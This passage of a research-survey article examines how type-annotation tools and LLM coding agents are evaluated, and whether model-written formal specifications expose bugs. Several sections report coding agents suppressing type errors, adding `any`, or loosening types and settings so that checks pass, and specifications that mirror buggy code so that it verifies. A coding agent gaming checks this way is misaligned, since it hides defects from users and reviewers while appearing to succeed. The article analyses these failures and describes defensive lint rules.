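Researchers usually test annotation tools as Dong and colleagues did, by removing human annotations and measuring how many the tools restore. On popular Python projects, the best tools now reproduce about 85% of the human annotations exactly. A tool can score well on this test and still write annotations that a type checker rejects as inconsistent with the code, or it can satisfy the type checker while matching few of the human annotations.

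### Four ways to score an annotation

The strictest measure is exact match, the share of annotations that are identical to the human ones. Outer match compares only the outermost type, so `list[str]` counts as correct where the human wrote `list[int]`. The two measures can give very different results. On one dataset, 18.5% of the types that Aman and colleagues' tool Typify inferred for variables matched the human ones exactly, while 55.3% had the right outer type.

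Dong and colleagues introduced a third measure, similarity, for their benchmark TypyBench. It treats two types as similar if they support the same operations. For types t and t′ with nothing nested inside them,

s(t, t′) = (number of operations both types support) / (number of operations at least one supports)

The count leaves out operations that every Python object has. Whole numbers (`int`) and numbers with fractions (`float`) share most of their arithmetic, so the pair scores 0.6, while `int` and text (`str`) score 0.06. `Sequence`, a general type for ordered collections, scores 0.7 against `list`, which also lets a program add and remove elements.

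When both types have others nested inside them, the score is the average of the outer and inner scores:

S(T, T′) = ½ × (s(outer, outer′) + S(inner, inner′))

For `list[int]` against `Sequence[float]`, this gives ½ × (0.7 + 0.6) = 0.65. If a type allows alternatives, such as "`int` or `str`", the measure takes the best pairing between the two sets of alternatives and divides its total score by the size of the larger set. Plain `int` therefore scores 0.5 against "`int` or `str`".

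The measures can rank the same predictions differently:

| Human annotation | Model's annotation | Exact match | Outer match | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Sequence[float]` | `list[int]` | no | no | 0.65 |
| `list[int]` | `list[str]` | no | yes | 0.53 |
| `list[int]` | `list` | no | yes | 0.50 |
| `int` | `str` | no | no | 0.06 |

Dong and colleagues average the outer and inner scores instead of multiplying them because developers often start by writing only the outer type. Multiplying them would give a bare `list` no credit.

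The fourth measure is the number of errors a type checker reports after the annotations are added. It needs no human annotations, so it also works on untyped code. But a tool can get a very good score by writing `Any` everywhere.

None of the four would notice the shop's mistake about cents and euros if the human and the model both wrote `amount: int`.

### From trained predictors to general models

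The first deep neural network for predicting TypeScript types was DeepTyper (2018). It chose from a fixed list of 11,830 types, so it could predict a type defined by a new project only if that type had appeared in the training data. *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?* (Yee and Guha, 2023) reports that DeepTyper's first choice matched the human annotation 56.9% of the time. DeepTyper also gave 15.4% of variables different types in different places. LambdaNet (2020) represented a program as a graph of the dependencies between its variables, which let it predict a project's own types. Its accuracy was 64.2%, measured on a different set of projects.

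Typilus (2020) applied graph networks to predicting Python types. TypeWriter (2020) searched through a model's guesses and used a type checker to validate them. TypeT5 (2023) started from a model already trained on code and gave it the target function's callers and callees, along with types it had already predicted. For TypeScript, OpenTau (2023) split programs into smaller parts and trained a model specifically to fill in missing types.

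Yee and Guha questioned the practice of scoring these tools against human annotations, because a programmer converting a JavaScript project to TypeScript often has none and needs a program that compiles. Yee and Guha ran DeepTyper, LambdaNet and InCoder, a general code model, on 513 widely used JavaScript packages. With the best of the three, 69% of files passed the type checker, but only 21% of packages did.

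The gap is large because one bad annotation makes a package fail. If a package needed 100 annotations and each had an independent 99% chance of being acceptable, all 100 would be acceptable only 37% of the time. The error may also appear where the program uses a value rather than at the faulty annotation, which makes automatic repair harder.

Passing the type checker isn't a complete measure of an annotation's accuracy. Yee and Guha give the example of a JavaScript function that returns `x + x`. One caller passes `1` and gets `2`, and another passes `"a"` and gets `"aa"`. TypeScript rejects "number or string" as the type of `x` because it doesn't allow `+` between two values of that type. The annotation `any` passes, but it gives a reader no information about what the function accepts.

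General-purpose language models now do much of this work, often together with a checker. *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a loop in which a model generates annotations, a checker tests them, and the model repairs the ones that fail. Coding assistants can also search other files for evidence, which most of the earlier predictors couldn't do.

### Fewer errors than the human annotations

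TypyBench tested general models from 2024 on 50 Python repositories, one file at a time. The six larger models had average similarity scores between 0.75 and 0.80. These averages count missing annotations as zero, and similarity was about 0.9 among the annotations the models supplied.

Exact matches with human annotations became much less common as types became more deeply nested. GPT-4o matched the human annotation exactly 79% of the time for simple types, 50% at the third level of nesting and 35% at the fifth. Its similarity to the human annotations stayed above 0.73 at every level, so many of its complex types were close to the human ones. However, a type can be close by this measure and still have the wrong element type deep inside.

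The models rank very differently by error count than by similarity. GPT-4o had the highest similarity, at 0.804, but its annotations led to an average of 366.0 mypy errors per repository. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly lower on similarity, at 0.788, but averaged 127.1 errors. The human annotations averaged 141.8.

The averages don't show that Claude annotated the code more correctly than its developers. Claude's annotations had more errors than the human ones on 29 of the repositories. The human average also depends heavily on a few projects: four of the 47 repositories with reported counts account for just over half of all the human errors, while eleven have none, so no tool could have fewer errors there. Where Claude did better, it may have corrected human mistakes or written looser types that conflict with less code, and the averages don't distinguish between these explanations.

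A low error count doesn't by itself mean that a model's annotations are accurate. Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, averaged 187.5 errors, fewer than GPT-4o and every other larger model except Claude. But its similarity was only 0.363, and it left out about half of the annotations, so mypy couldn't report conflicts with them.

Dong and colleagues also gave GPT-4o three small repositories, each all at once instead of file by file. Errors fell in all three, from 84 to 15, from 17 to 4, and from 6 to 0. Similarity rose in the first repository but fell sharply in the other two, in one case from 0.915 to 0.696. The researchers suspect the model found it harder to pick out the right information from a long input and to produce every annotation in the required format.

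*Co-Evolution of Types and Dependencies* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates accuracy from consistency most clearly. Its tool, PyTIR, maps which functions and variables in a repository depend on which others, and starts with those that depend on the fewest. After the model annotates something, PyTIR runs mypy. If mypy reports a conflict, PyTIR removes an annotation and prompts the model for another, usually including the error message. If several attempts fail, PyTIR writes `Any`.

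On 12 repositories, the full tool's annotations exactly matched the human ones 84% of the time and introduced 554 errors in total. Sun and colleagues then removed one part at a time. Without the map of dependencies, the exact match rate was 81% and the annotations introduced 659 errors. With the map but without the repair loop, the rate was also 81%, but the annotations introduced 3,478 errors, more than five times as many as without the map.

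This kind of repair loop is useful for annotating code that already works, but it can hide a mistake. If a model annotated a Python version of the shop's `invoiceEmail` as returning `str`, mypy would report a mismatch because the body returns a list. PyTIR changes only annotations, so it would discard `str`. The model's next attempt would probably be `list[str]`, which passes and leaves no sign of the mismatch in the final file.

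Sun and colleagues recognise that errors in the source code can cause the tool to produce wrong annotations, and before running their tests they masked the type errors that mypy had found. They also suggest that developers treat a leftover `Any` as a sign that the code around it needs inspection. That helps when the loop fails, but in `invoiceEmail` the loop would probably succeed and leave no `Any`.

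### Accuracy in 2026

*Prompt Less, Infer More* (Oh, Pradel and Oh, 2026) compared newer tools on 12 of the TypyBench projects, with nearly 13,000 parameters and return values to annotate. It measured exact matches after converting equivalent spellings to a common form, so Python's `Optional[int]` and `Union[int, None]` counted as the same type. TypeT5, the strongest specialised tool tested, reached 69.30%. Aider, a general coding assistant, did better with each of the three models tried with it.

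SALT, a type annotation tool built on Aider, tries to infer types by analysing the code before it queries a model. It uses the values that callers pass to a function and the types required by other functions that receive those values. Where this evidence is clear, SALT writes the annotation itself. It then queries the model about a function whose types would help settle many others, and repeats the analysis with the answer. Before any model call, the analysis correctly settled 27% of the types, and 95% of the annotations it made were right.

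| Tool and model | Exact match | Estimated model cost | New checker alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeT5 | 69.30% | – | – |
| Aider, Gemma 4 | 72.03% | run locally | 2,049 |
| SALT, Gemma 4 | 76.76% | run locally | 1,865 |
| Aider, gpt-oss | 82.41% | $35.25 | 925 |
| SALT, gpt-oss | 84.06% | $9.59 | 911 |
| Aider, GLM-4.7 | 84.13% | $285.08 | 997 |
| SALT, GLM-4.7 | 85.82% | $61.19 | 1,012 |

With the two stronger models, SALT mainly saves money. It cut the estimated cost by 73% to 79% but raised accuracy by less than two percentage points, and the gain with gpt-oss wasn't quite statistically significant.

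Oh and colleagues also ran both tools with GPT-5.5, a more capable model. Aider matched 92.71% of the human annotations and SALT 93.09%, a difference of about six annotations out of 1,606. To save money, the researchers removed annotations from only a tenth of the files. The other files kept their human annotations, which gave the model evidence it wouldn't have in an untyped project, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Part of the improvement may come from the easier task.

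The benchmark may overstate the accuracy of all these tools. Its projects include Flask, FastAPI and Black, whose annotated source code is public, so the models may have been trained on the correct annotations. Dong and colleagues found some evidence of this in the 2024 models, which averaged a similarity of 0.705 on repositories created before 2024 and 0.649 on later ones, though the newer repositories may also have been harder for other reasons. Oh and colleagues chose projects in which developers had annotated at least 95% of functions, and they acknowledge that poorly annotated projects may differ.

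Names help a model guess types, but they can also lead it to the wrong type even when its prompt contains code that shows the right one. In the Python project poetry, the function `publish` has a parameter named `cert`, for a certificate. Its caller passes either a `Path`, Python's type for file locations, or nothing. Aider's prompt included the caller's code, but the model described `cert` as a "certificate file path" and chose text or nothing, presumably because programs often store paths as text. SALT traced the value from the caller and got the type right.

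Typify avoids this kind of guess where it can, because it infers types from how a program uses its values. Aman and colleagues designed this inference step not to guess when it finds no uses, though a later step fills some of the gaps by looking for similar code in an annotated collection. Without any neural model, Typify exactly matched 62.7% of variable types, 43.0% of parameter types and 38.4% of return types on a standard Python dataset. Adding predictions from Type4Py, an earlier neural tool, as a fallback raised these to 75.0%, 60.0% and 48.0%. SALT was tested on a different dataset, so these results don't show how the two tools compare. Typify's attraction is its speed, at about five milliseconds per type.

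Recent evidence for TypeScript is scarcer. In *AgenticTyper*, Pohle (2026) used agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add types to two private JavaScript projects totalling 81,000 lines. The agents wrote the types in comments that TypeScript's checker can read. After each edit, a script compared the compiled program with the original and alerted the agent to any change in behaviour. The agents resolved all 633 initial type errors in 20 minutes for about $25, a job that had previously taken an experienced developer a working day.

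The agents suppressed many of those errors instead of finding the right type. When an agent couldn't resolve an error without changing the program's behaviour, it inserted a comment telling the checker to expect an error there. Pohle counts 383 of these suppressions as necessary and another 26 as avoidable. If each covered one of the original errors, the agents suppressed nearly two thirds of the original errors.

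Suppression was often the right response, since some valid JavaScript doesn't fit TypeScript's rules. The agents also had instructions to mark actual bugs for a person to review. But Pohle hasn't yet measured whether the agents' types are correct, so the study shows only that agents can quickly get an old project through a basic check.

### What the checker lets through

The last column of the SALT table gives the number of type-related alarms from Pyrefly, a Python type checker, excluding those already present in the original code. With either tool, GLM-4.7 matched more human annotations than gpt-oss but also caused more alarms.

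Some of the differences in alarms may come from `Any`, which suppresses them. Across the three models, Aider wrote 82.3% more standalone `Any` annotations than SALT. Two thirds of Aider's, and about half of SALT's, were in places where the developers had written something else. In the remaining cases the developers had written `Any` too, so the annotation isn't always a sign of a poor tool. (How often coding agents use TypeScript's `any` in pull requests is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

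Oh and colleagues also tested whether the checker reacts to annotations that differ from the human ones. They replaced each such annotation with `Any` and ran Pyrefly again. The number of alarms should have fallen if the annotation had been causing one, but it didn't change for about 71% of the mismatches.

They take this as a sign that many of the mismatches are plausible alternatives. Some surely are, but others may be wrong in ways the checker can't detect. For example, a wrong parameter type may not cause a conflict if every caller of the function is untyped. The experiment can't show how many of the 71% are harmless differences and how many are undetected mistakes. Either way, passing the check is no reason to prefer the model's annotation to the human one.

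*Automating Just-In-Time Python Type Annotation Updating* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the checker's judgement more directly, though on a different task. It presents TypeUp, a tool that revises an annotation after somebody changes the code. The study tested TypeUp on 500 past changes in which developers had updated both the code and its annotation, and counted a proposal as correct if it exactly matched the developers' new annotation. TypeUp ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, so its accuracy is out of date, but the comparison with the checker is still informative.

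TypeUp proposed annotations for 472 of the 500 cases, and 359 were correct. Xue and colleagues then added Pyre, another Python type checker, as a filter. When Pyre rejected a proposal, TypeUp generated another, up to five times, and stopped if none passed.

| | Correct | Incorrect | No annotation | Share of proposals correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeUp alone | 359 | 113 | 28 | 76.1% |
| TypeUp with Pyre | 326 | 62 | 112 | 84.0% |

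The filter made the remaining annotations more reliable, but Pyre still accepted 62 that differed from the developers' choice. It also rejected some correct ones, and the total number of correct annotations fell by 33. Xue and colleagues attribute both kinds of error to complicated project code, particularly project-defined types, which made up about 70% of the types in their dataset.

A tool that keeps only the annotations that the type checker accepts will discard some correct ones and keep some wrong ones. That may be acceptable for documentation, but not for finding bugs, because a rejected annotation may be the one that reveals a bug.

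### When the human annotation is wrong

All of these accuracy scores use the human annotation as the right answer. That is reasonable for a large benchmark, but developers forget to update annotations, and sometimes more than one type is acceptable.

Xue and colleagues found a function in the build tool meson that had once returned a number and two strings. A developer removed one of the strings but didn't update the annotation, which stayed wrong for more than two years. An evaluation that scores models on restoring the original annotation would have counted this wrong one as correct.

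They used Pyre to look for more cases like this and found 25 outdated annotations in 10 projects. They submitted TypeUp's corrections without telling the developers that a tool had written them. The developers merged 18 unchanged and accepted two more after changes. One developer explained that the function had gained support for a list of values and people had forgotten to update the type. Because Pyre found the candidates, the study would have missed outdated annotations that didn't cause a conflict.

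Exact match can also count a usable annotation as wrong. In a FastAPI example from Oh and colleagues, the developers declared a parameter as a list of model fields, while Aider proposed a `Sequence` of model fields. Aider's answer counted as wrong, even though the code shown only loops over the fields, which a `Sequence` allows.

In other cases the human-written type contains information that the code doesn't. One function in Oh and colleagues' study builds a list and returns it, so SALT's analysis inferred `list`. The developer had written `Sequence`, which allows the function to return another kind of collection later. Another function has a parameter called `border_style`. Every call in the project passes text, so the analysis inferred text, but the function is part of a public interface that also accepts a `Style` object. In 121 of the 169 mistakes that SALT's analysis made before calling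 a model, the inferred type was narrower than the one the developer intended.

The `border_style` case matters more than the FastAPI one, even though exact match counts each as a single error. If a tool annotates `border_style` as text, the checker will reject outside code that correctly passes a `Style` object. Using `Sequence` instead of a list in the FastAPI function would probably cause no trouble.

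Developers rejected five of TypeUp's 25 corrections. One of the five changed a function's return type to allow a list of strings as well as a dictionary. The developer replied, "None of the data paths contains a list of strings." The developer knew what data the function would receive in practice, which a model might be unable to infer from the code alone.

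## How often do coding agents loosen the types they are checked against?

When the checker reports an error, an agent that can edit the types can correct the code, or it can loosen a type so that the checker tests less and the error disappears. The main count covers TypeScript code that agents wrote between December 2024 and July 2025. On average, a change proposed by an agent added nine times as many uses of `any` as one proposed by a human developer. The count doesn't measure how many of those additions silenced an error.

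### Four ways to silence one error

Suppose the shop's `invoiceEmail` function now uses `find`, which returns the first matching element, or `undefined` if nothing matches:

```typescript
function invoiceEmail(customer: Customer): string {
  const match = customer.emails.find(e => e.forInvoices);
  return match.address;   // error: match may be undefined
}
```

Under strict settings the compiler rejects the last line, because a customer may have no address marked for invoices. Any of these changes makes the error disappear:

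- `match!.address` uses a non-null assertion, which tells the compiler that `match` is not `undefined`.
- `(match as Email).address` uses a type assertion, which tells it that `match` is an `Email`.
- `(match as any).address` switches off checking for the value.
- A comment reading `// @ts-expect-error` on the line above suppresses every type error on that line.

All four versions behave exactly like the rejected one, because the compiler removes types before the program runs. The function still crashes for a customer with no marked address. A real fix requires deciding where that customer's invoice should go. The request may not have covered this, so the error was a good reason to ask the shop owner.

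Each change enlarges S, the set from the first section of programs that satisfy the written statement, much as a weak specification does. Using `any` enlarges it more than using `!`. With `!`, the compiler still rejects a misspelling such as `match!.adress`, but with `any` it accepts the misspelling. The typescript-eslint project, which maintains extra checks for TypeScript, calls `any` "infectious" in its guide *Avoiding anys with Linting and TypeScript* because values computed from an `any` tend to become `any` too.

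### Counting `any` in pull requests

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compares pull requests from coding agents and human developers on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. The study started with a public dataset of 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and 5,080 from humans.

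A script first selected pull requests that changed a TypeScript file and either edited types or mentioned them. This gave 1,083 from agents and 655 from humans. GPT-4o then judged whether each one was about types, and a second GPT-4o agent reviewed each judgement. The final sample had 545 agent pull requests and 269 human ones.

The agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request on average, and the humans 0.24 times. A gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷), but it is only about a third of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.32), so the standard deviation is about 6. Since a pull request can't add fewer than zero, a spread that wide around an average of 2.16 suggests that most agent pull requests added few or none and a small number added a great many. Lee and colleagues write that agents are nine times "more likely" to introduce `any`, but nine is the ratio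 of the averages, and the ratio of the likelihoods could be much smaller.

The agents also differed from one another:

| | `any` added for each one removed | Different advanced type features per pull request | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 2.34 | 5.50 | 60.3% |
| Cursor | 2.46 | 5.96 | 50.6% |
| Claude Code | more than 1 | 6.74 | 50.0% |
| Devin | more than 1 | 5.79 | 42.4% |
| Copilot | less than 1 | 5.57 | 33.0% |
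| Humans | – | 2.66 | 25.3% |

### Were the agents silencing errors?

Lee and colleagues conclude that current agents prioritize getting code to compile over keeping types sound. They may be right, but their data also fit other explanations.

Agents used more of every advanced type feature in the study, including the safe ones. Relative to the spread, the gap between agents and humans was much wider for these features than for `any` (d = 1.45). Agents may have added more of everything because they wrote more new code per pull request. Lee and colleagues counted `any` per pull request, not per line of new code, so this could also explain their `any` figures.

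Code that uses some of those features also tends to contain `any`. *Let Functions Speak* (2026) looked at definitions that work with arbitrary functions in the 100 most-starred TypeScript projects on GitHub in March 2026. Every definition it examined described such a function as `(...args: any[]) => any`, which contains `any` twice. There are safer ways to write this, but an agent that copies the usual one isn't hiding an error.

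The agents' tasks probably differed as well. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) sorts pull requests from the same agents by purpose, across all languages. Copilot submitted more bug fixes (1,993) than new features (1,661), while the other four agents submitted more features than fixes. Copilot was also the only agent that removed more uses of `any` than it added. Its better record may partly reflect the kind of tasks it did, because new features need new types, while a bug fix can tighten existing ones.

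The selection of pull requests could also have widened the gap. The prompt for GPT-4o listed converting `any` to a specific type as an example of a type-related change. If more of the human pull requests qualified in that way, that would have lowered the human average. Lee and colleagues report that the GPT-4o stage made no mistakes, but they tested the filters on only 50 hand-labelled pull requests, so the result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

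Above all, a finished pull request doesn't show whether the agent wrote `any` in response to a compiler error or started with it. The check is equally weak in both cases, but only the first is loosening, and identifying it requires the agent's log of edits and compiler messages. The data are also old for this field. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), the agent pull requests in the dataset date from December 2024 to July 2025. No comparable count seems to exist for 2026 agents.

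### What the acceptance rates show

Projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' type-related pull requests and 25.3% of the humans'. Lee and colleagues find this surprising given how much the agents used `any`, and suggest that projects may be accumulating type problems unintentionally. They also warn that the agents and humans may have worked on different tasks, and that a higher acceptance rate doesn't prove reviewers overlooked anything.

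The rejection rates make the comparison much weaker. Projects rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests but only 2.6% of the humans'. That leaves about 72% of the human pull requests neither accepted nor rejected, compared with 12% of the agents'. Among those with a decision, projects accepted about 52% from agents and 91% from humans, which reverses the gap. But this second comparison includes only about 75 human pull requests, and maintainers may have ignored some human pull requests that they would otherwise have rejected.

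The rates also don't show whether `any` affected reviewers' decisions. A reviewer may notice an `any` and accept it because the rest of the change is worthwhile. A better test would be to compare agent pull requests that add `any` with similar ones that don't, and to ask the reviewers what they noticed.

Reviewers may well miss some loosened types, since an `any` is easy to overlook in a long change. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agent-written code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

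### Suppressions that a person can find

Pohle's AgenticTyper, the tool that added types to two old JavaScript projects, prompts agents to give a reason in each `@ts-expect-error` comment. They should request human review if they suspect a bug, and give a neutral explanation if the code is valid but TypeScript can't describe it.

The tool's hook is a script that compares the compiled program with the original after each edit. If an agent tried to fix `invoiceEmail` by adding code for customers with no marked address, the hook would alert the agent to the change. The agent should then leave the code alone and mark the line as a bug, which is sensible because the shop owner has to decide what happens to those invoices. But the hook would not detect an added `!` or `any`, because neither changes the compiled JavaScript. Only the agent's instructions discourage loose types.

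The agents relied more heavily on suppression comments in the smaller project (56 for 63 errors) than in the larger one (353 for 570). All the avoidable suppressions were in the larger project. Some arose because an agent suppressed the same problem everywhere it appeared instead of at its source.

A reviewer would thus have about 400 comments to read, and Pohle doesn't say how many of them mark bugs. Reading only the ones that do would save time, but the reviewer would be relying on the agent to have sorted the comments correctly.

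*CodeCureAgent* (2025) divides the work similarly for warnings from code analysis tools. One agent decides whether a warning is genuine, and another fixes the genuine ones and suppresses the rest. It can suppress a warning with a comment that hides all warnings on the line, including any genuine one that appears there later. TypeScript's `@ts-expect-error` has the same weakness while the original error remains, but the compiler reports the comment once the line has no error to suppress.

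Pohle has built only the first of three planned phases, which uses TypeScript's basic checks. The second phase will require types throughout, and the third will turn on strict checking, which often requires code changes that then need tests. Stricter checks find more errors, so the agents may need to suppress more of them, or may make more mistakes in trying to avoid suppressions.

### What strict settings remove

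A project can limit loosening by making the checker stricter and preventing the agent from changing its settings. If a parameter has no annotation and the compiler can't infer its type, TypeScript normally treats it as `any`. The setting `noImplicitAny` makes this an error. It is part of the `strict` group of settings, as is the check for `undefined` that found the problem in `invoiceEmail`. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026) lists `strict` among the defaults kept from TypeScript 6.0, but Microsoft said when it introduced the default that a project can still set `strict` to false. An agent that can edit the settings file could switch off these checks for the whole project with one line.

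Even `strict` allows an `any` that somebody writes out. For that a project needs a linter, a tool that reports unwanted patterns in code. The rules from typescript-eslint cover most of the escape hatches:

| Escape hatch | What reports it |
|---|---|
| `any` from a missing annotation | `noImplicitAny`, part of `strict` |
| `any` written in the code | `no-explicit-any` |
| `any` returned by a built-in function such as `JSON.parse` | five `no-unsafe-*` rules, which report risky uses of the value |
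| `match as Email` | `no-unsafe-type-assertion` |
| `match!` | `no-non-null-assertion` |
| `@ts-ignore` or `@ts-expect-error` | a rule on suppression comments |

The lint rule on suppression comments bans `@ts-ignore` but by default allows `@ts-expect-error` with an explanation of at least three characters, which an agent can easily supply. A comment can also turn off lint rules. Another plugin can require a reason for each such comment, and a project can search for these comments or have its build reject new ones.

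Banning every `any` would be too strict for some projects. According to typescript-eslint's *no-explicit-any*, `any` may be necessary while a project is still moving to TypeScript, when an outside package has no types, or when code is too complex for the type system to describe. `unknown` is often the better choice because it also accepts every value, but the program must check the value's type before using it.

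Strict rules also can't tell whether the code that satisfies them is right. An agent could end `invoiceEmail` with this line:

```typescript
return match?.address ?? "";
```

If there is no match, the function now returns an empty string. The line uses no escape hatch and passes every rule in the table, but the shop will try to send an invoice to an empty address. This may be worse than the crash, which somebody would have noticed. Pohle's hook would catch the line in an existing project because the line changes the compiled program, but in newly written code the hook has no earlier version to compare it with.

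Some loosened types are accurate. If the agent changes the declared result to `string | undefined` and returns `match?.address`, the signature shows that an address may be missing. The compiler then reports an error in each caller that requires an address.

The cents-and-euros mistake also passes strict checks. The wrong type there was an ordinary, specific one, and the generator didn't need an escape hatch.

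### How much precision helps an agent

Stricter types also make the agent's work harder. *In Support Of Shitty Types* (Ronacher, 2025) describes experiments in which agents performed worse when type checking was part of their workflow. An agent would get the code running, then run the check, find type errors, and sometimes try repeatedly to fix them without making progress. This used up its context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. Checking after every edit used even more.

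Complicated types caused the most trouble. Ronacher, a programmer who likes Rust and TypeScript, found that agents couldn't understand the elaborate types in TanStack Router, a TypeScript library, and responded to errors with changes that didn't help. In his experience, agents did better with Go because its types are simple and its compiler enforces them. He suggests that an agent may need only a rough idea of a value's type, and that loose type hints have more merit than he had thought.

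*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) takes the opposite view and recommends strict compilers as a safeguard, arguing that a type error stops a program from running until its parts agree. That is true of Go and Rust, but TypeScript code can run with type errors because tools such as Bun, which Ronacher mentions, discard most of the types without checking them.

Ronacher gives no figures, and the essay dates from August 2025, so the details may not hold for newer models. Agents certainly spend less time waiting for the type checker now. Microsoft reports that building the code editor VS Code takes 10.6 seconds with TypeScript 7.0, down from 125.7 with version 6.0. But agents still have to read the error messages and act on them. Endoh's Python runs took longer with a strict checker, which also suggests that strict checking slows agents down.

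Ronacher's argument is about how well agents get work done, and rough types may well be enough for that. A type meant to catch the agent's mistakes has to be precise enough to conflict with them. But if the types are so complicated that the agent can't resolve an error, the easiest way to finish is to add an `any` or a suppression comment. Simple types that the compiler enforces, like Go's, avoid much of that problem, but they can express less of what the user wants.

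## Do specifications written by a model expose errors in the code?

In most languages, a type can require a function to return a list of numbers, but only a specification can require the numbers to be in order. A specification can therefore expose errors that a type would miss. It does so only if it describes what the code is required to do, and a model that can see the code may describe what the code actually does instead. In one study, three models each wrote specifications for 903 incorrect programs, and each model's specifications exposed the error in only about a quarter of them.

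### An empty list is in order

Suppose the requirement is to sort a list of whole numbers. This Dafny method has a plausible postcondition:

```dafny
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] <= ys[j]
{
  return [];
}
```

The `ensures` line requires that no element of the output be greater than a later one. The method returns an empty list for every input, which satisfies the specification because an empty list has no elements out of order. The specification doesn't require the output to contain the same elements as the input. Adding `ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)`, which requires both lists to contain the same numbers equally often, would make Dafny reject the method. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, the sample specification for a similar sorting task begins with this requirement.

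If the author wrote `<` instead of `<=` in the first postcondition, the specification would reject a correct program. For example, the sorted form of 3, 1, 3 is 1, 3, 3, which contains two equal numbers.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, define both kinds of error against the requirement. Let R be the set of input-output pairs that the requirement allows, and F the set that the formal specification allows. The specification is

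- sound if F lies inside R, so that it accepts nothing the requirement forbids, and
- complete if R lies inside F, so that it rejects nothing the requirement allows.

A faithful specification is both sound and complete. The postcondition that requires only order is complete but unsound, since it accepts an empty list as the sorted form of 3, 1, 3. The version with `<` is incomplete, since it rejects the correct result, 1, 3, 3.

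Preconditions can also be too strict or too loose. If the precondition of `Sort` excluded lists with repeated numbers, the proof wouldn't cover those lists, and a program that mishandled them could pass. If the precondition of a search method didn't require a sorted list, even though the original requirement guaranteed one, the verifier might fail to prove that correct code is correct.

### Specifications for 903 wrong programs

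In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues used 1,403 short C programs people had written for 500 programming-contest problems. One program for each problem was correct, and the other 903 gave wrong answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro received each problem's text and a program, with no hint about whether the program was correct, and wrote specifications in ACSL, a specification language for C. The verifier Frama-C then had 30 seconds to prove that each program satisfied its specification.

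A faithful specification should make verification fail if the program is wrong. But verification can also fail because the specification has an unrelated mistake or the proof is too hard. To separate these cases, the researchers turned each specification into checks that stop the program when it violates one. They then ran the program on up to 40 contest tests, giving priority to those it was known to fail. The results put each specification into a class:

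- Correct: the verifier rejects the program, and the checks stop it on more than 40% of the tests it fails.
- Wrong: the verifier rejects the program, but the checks miss at least 60% of the failures, so the verifier probably objected to something other than the bug.
- Weak: the verifier accepts the program, the checks miss at least 60% of the failures, and they stop at most 10% of the runs that give the right answer.
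- Misled: the verifier accepts the program, but the checks catch more of the failures than that or stop more of the right answers.

A last class holds specifications for which too few tests ran or too many timed out. The results for the 903 wrong programs were as follows:

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid ACSL | 413 | 176 | 390 |
| Program rejected, specification correct | 222 | 235 | 219 |
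| Program rejected, specification wrong | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Program rejected, specification unclassified | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Program accepted, specification misled | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Program accepted, specification weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |

For all three models, between 24% and 26% of wrong programs had a correct specification. GPT-5.5 made far fewer syntax errors, but the tests couldn't classify many of its more complex specifications, so its true share may be higher.

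The "correct" label sets no limit on how many right answers a specification may reject, so even one that rejected every output would qualify. However, the researchers labelled 150 specifications by hand and judged 41 correct, compared with 29 under the test-based rules, so the rules don't seem to have inflated the count.

The distinction between weak and misled specifications is less reliable. If the verifier has proved that a program satisfies its specification, a test should trigger a check only when the input violates the precondition. A postcondition that copied the program's wrong formula would therefore never fail a test, and the rules would classify it as weak. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are misled by wrong code more often than they write specifications that are too weak. Their hand labels support this, with 48 misled and 27 weak, but the total number of wrong programs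 accepted is firmer evidence than the split.

Human contestants wrote all of the incorrect programs, so the experiment doesn't test whether a generator that misreads a requirement while writing the code would misread it again while writing the specification. On the other hand, the researchers turned off the models' thinking mode, which probably lowered the scores.

### What a verification pass is worth

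A verification pass is a reasonable measure of success when researchers already know that the program is correct. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) tested how well models write specifications for 700 Java programs that people had checked. Before any repair, DeepSeek-V3 had the highest pass rate, 16.6%. Prompts aimed at specific errors then improved the models' success rates by about 25%. The paper defines a specification as complete if it states every property of the program. This definition compares the specification with the code rather than with a requirement, so a complete specification of a wrong program would describe its bug in full.

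One of Wang and colleagues' correct programs shows how a higher pass rate can come from ignoring the requirement. The task is to count the cells in the nth diamond of a sequence. The first diamond is a single cell, and each later one adds all the cells that share a side with the one before. The program correctly returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote a postcondition that the result equals this formula, and the verifier proved it immediately. When GPT-5.5 saw the requirement as well, it defined the count step by step, as the requirement does, and the verifier couldn't prove that the formula matches that count.

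The specification that passed came entirely from the program, so a wrong formula would probably have passed in the same way.

The 500 correct programs show the same pattern. Averaged over the three models, 22.7% of programs passed when the model saw only the code, 18.5% when it saw the code and the requirement, and 9.3% when it saw the requirement and only the function's signature. Choosing the method with the highest pass rate would therefore mean hiding the requirement from the model.

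To judge what a pass says about the code, one has to compare how often correct and wrong programs pass. When the models saw both the requirement and the code, the rates were:

| | Correct programs that passed | Wrong programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% |
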